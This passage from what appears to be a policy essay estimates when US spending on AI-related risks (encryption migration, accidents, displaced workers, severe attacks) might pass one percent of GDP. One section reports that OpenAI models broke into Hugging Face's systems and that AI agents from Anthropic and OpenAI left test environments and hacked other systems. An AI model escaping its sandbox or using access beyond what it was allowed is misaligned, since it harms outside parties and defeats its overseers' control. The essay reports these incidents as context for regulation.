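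Rushing the federal government's move to post-quantum cryptography would probably make it more expensive, because the current plan saves money by going slowly. In a June memorandum, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), budget director Russell Vought tells agencies to make the change when they replace equipment anyway. He gives them until the end of 2030 to protect their most sensitive data, until 2031 to replace digital signatures on the same systems, and until 2035 to finish the rest. The executive order behind the memorandum also calls for officials to look for savings and requires certain contractors to meet federal security standards by the end of 2030 (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, 2026). Those contractors will presumably pass some of the cost on to the government.

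Many agencies could not use a sudden appropriation well. *Quantum Computing* (2026), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in October that none of 24 major agencies had fully prepared for the change. Some lacked a process for estimating how much money they would need. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the audit, is in line to chair the Senate's homeland security committee in January and could use that position to ask for those estimates.

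The table sets these responses side by side. Each share is of GDP in the year Congress approved the money.

| Event | Main response | New federal money | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | Recovery, security, war | $40 billion in the first law | 0.4% |
| SolarWinds intrusion, 2020 | Repairs to federal networks | $1.65 billion | 0.007% |
| Colonial Pipeline attack, 2021 | Rules for pipelines, grants | About $2 billion | 0.008% |
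| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Restricted access, briefings | No known appropriation | Close to zero |
| Weak encryption, December 2026 | Advice to switch faster | None by 5 December | Zero so far |

The last row could change quickly, because federal funding was due to expire on 11 December and Congress could add money for encryption to its next funding bill. But appropriators may not want to fund it with a single large sum. When the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its defence bill in November, Mitch McConnell argued that deterring America's adversaries was a bigger project than "one-time surges of cash".

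### Accidents and the case for limits

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody intended them to. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner, and that this and other breaches led some technology and government leaders to renew their calls for curbs on AI. Voters might reasonably want the company to pay for the damage and prevent another breach, but it is harder to see why they would want the government to build more AI.

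European governments have reacted in much this way. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can restrict a model's sale and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A large fine would bring in more public money than the investigation cost. Some lawyers doubt the law covers such tests, because it exempts research.

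On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The checks would need inspectors and computers, but they would cost far less than £30 billion a year, which is one percent of British GDP.

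Nuclear power suggests that such oversight can be cheap. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American regulators stopped licensing reactors for about a year and wrote stricter rules. Orders for new plants had already slowed, and nobody ordered another for about three decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now costs roughly $1 billion a year and recovers most of that in fees from the industry. An AI regulator of the same size would cost 0.003 percent of GDP before fees.

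Accidents can still be very expensive. In 2016 Japan's government estimated that the Fukushima nuclear disaster would cost 21.5 trillion yen in clean-up and compensation, about 4 percent of a year's GDP, although the payments will stretch over decades and electricity companies owe much of the money. Restrictions can also cost money. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay its power companies about €2.4 billion, or 0.07 percent of GDP, because it had ordered their reactors to close early. If an AI accident ruined a region's economy, disaster relief could also exceed one percent of GDP, but few people would describe it as spending on AI.

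Whether an accident leads to public spending also depends on who owns the technology. When the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, Congress paid around $2 billion for a replacement because the government owned the fleet and wanted to keep flying. AI developers are private companies, so Congress would have no programme of its own to rebuild after an AI accident.

An accident could have a larger effect on public spending on safety research. Jones's case for spending heavily to reduce AI risk depends on a probability that sceptics can dismiss as a guess, and a serious accident would make that harder. Funding might then grow from tens of millions of dollars to perhaps a few billion before researchers ran out of useful ways to spend it.

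### How many lost jobs would cost one percent?

Support for displaced workers needs no such leap, because the cost is simply the number of workers multiplied by the benefit. If *N* people each receive *b* dollars a year, spending reaches the threshold when:

*N* × *b* = $310 billion

But in the United States, state unemployment insurance, which employers fund through payroll taxes, would cover part of the benefit without a new vote. It pays an average of about $470 a week for up to 26 weeks in most states, or about $12,200 for a worker who collects for the full period. If Congress promised displaced workers $30,000 a year, it would have to add only about $17,800 per person in the first year.

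| Promised yearly benefit | Workers needed if Congress pays all of it | Workers needed in year one if unemployment insurance pays its part |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 21 million | about 110 million |
| $30,000 | 10 million | 17 million |
| $45,000 | 7 million | 9 million |
| $60,000 | 5 million | 6 million |

At $30,000 per person, the first year of a new programme would pass one percent of GDP only if about 17 million people, a tenth of the American labour force of 171 million, lost their jobs to AI. That is more than the 15 million or so Americans who were unemployed at the worst point after the 2008 crash, but fewer than the 23 million in April 2020. Existing law also adds 13 weeks or more of benefits in states where unemployment has risen sharply. Including those 13 weeks raises the number of job losses needed to about 27 million.

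The table assumes that everyone qualifies for the average benefit. Many people would not, including most of the self-employed, and some states pay benefits for as little as 12 weeks. Congress would have to pay more for these workers from the start.

The cost to Congress would rise sharply in the second year of mass unemployment. Unemployment insurance suits people who will soon find another job, but some workers whose occupations disappear won't find one soon. If 10.3 million people lost their jobs at once and stayed out of work, and Congress promised each of them $30,000 a year, it would have to add about $183 billion to ordinary unemployment benefits in the first year, or 0.6 percent of GDP. By the second year those benefits would have run out, and Congress would have to pay the full $310 billion. Its largest spending vote could therefore come a year or more after the layoffs.

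#### Would Congress create such a benefit?

Congress responded generously when millions of people lost work within weeks in 2020, but it did much less when job losses came slowly. *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) estimates that competition from Chinese imports eliminated 2 million to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a benefit for workers who lose their jobs to imports, had existed since 1962. Even in its most expensive year, fiscal 1980, its cash payments came to about $1.6 billion, or 0.06 percent of GDP. Congress cut the programme the following year and let it lapse for new applicants in 2022.

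Job losses from AI might get a stronger response than those from imports did. Workers who lost their jobs to Chinese competition were concentrated in manufacturing towns, while office workers live in every congressional district and are more likely to vote. But if AI removed jobs gradually, mainly because companies stopped replacing people who left, Congress would not face a sudden crisis that forced it to act.

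Trade Adjustment Assistance was also slow to pay, because officials first had to certify that imports had contributed to each group's layoffs. Proving that AI had caused a layoff would be even harder, since a company may be cutting costs, losing customers and buying AI tools at the same time. The simplest solution is to extend benefits to everybody who is out of work. That could easily cost more than one percent of GDP in a severe slump, but it would count as ordinary unemployment relief, not as spending on AI. Legislators would have less reason to create a separate AI benefit if a general one reached the same people sooner.

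Governments could also protect jobs by restricting AI, which would add almost nothing to public spending. In August 2025, Illinois barred AI systems from providing therapy and left the work to licensed professionals. Legislators could do the same for other licensed occupations, such as teaching or law. Consumers would pay higher prices as a result. But restrictions would do little for people who had already lost their jobs, so a government facing millions of unemployed people would probably need to spend money as well.

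### If an attack were severe enough

AI-enabled attacks have done limited damage so far, so the small sums of 2026 may be a poor guide to spending after a catastrophe. If attackers used AI to cut off electricity in a dozen states for a month in winter, or to design a virus that killed tens of thousands of people, legislators would be under as much pressure as they were in September 2001, and many more households would need help. The pandemic relief laws showed that Congress can spend five percent of GDP in a year when people are dying and businesses are closed.

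Most of that money would go on relief and repairs, at least at first. Even a frightened Congress would find it difficult to spend more than one percent of GDP on AI itself to defend computer systems. The research firm Gartner forecast in 2025 that the world would spend about $240 billion on information security in 2026, less than one percent of American GDP. The government could pay for AI agents to find and fix flaws in the country's software, and the computing bill might be large. But the owners of power stations and hospitals would still have to test each fix before installing it, which would limit how fast the government could spend the money.

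The attack could instead lead to a halt in AI development. Voters would want to know where the attackers had got their model. If an American company had built it, Congress could order the company to withdraw it that week. Public opinion is already close to supporting a halt. In a September Quinnipiac poll, more than three quarters of adults said AI companies should at least slow down. The Mythos episode also suggests a halt is possible, since the first thing officials secured was a delay in its release.

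A halt would not remove the threat, though, because attackers could keep using models they had already downloaded and foreign laboratories could continue their work. Anthropic and OpenAI make this argument about encryption, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. Both companies would lose a great deal from a halt, but the point is a good one for defensive research.

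Congress might therefore restrict private companies and pay for a government programme at the same time, much as it did with nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly on the materials for atomic weapons, and by the early 1950s, during the Korean War, the Atomic Energy Commission was spending about half of one percent of GDP a year. Most of the increase paid for a nuclear arms race.

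If the government took over advanced AI and wanted to keep pace with other countries, it would have to replace much of the private investment it had stopped. The AI boom adds about $370 billion a year to that investment, so the public bill could easily exceed one percent of GDP. But just after an AI disaster, people are more likely to demand that AI be controlled than that it be developed quickly. A smaller defensive programme could run for years on the data centres the companies were no longer allowed to use.
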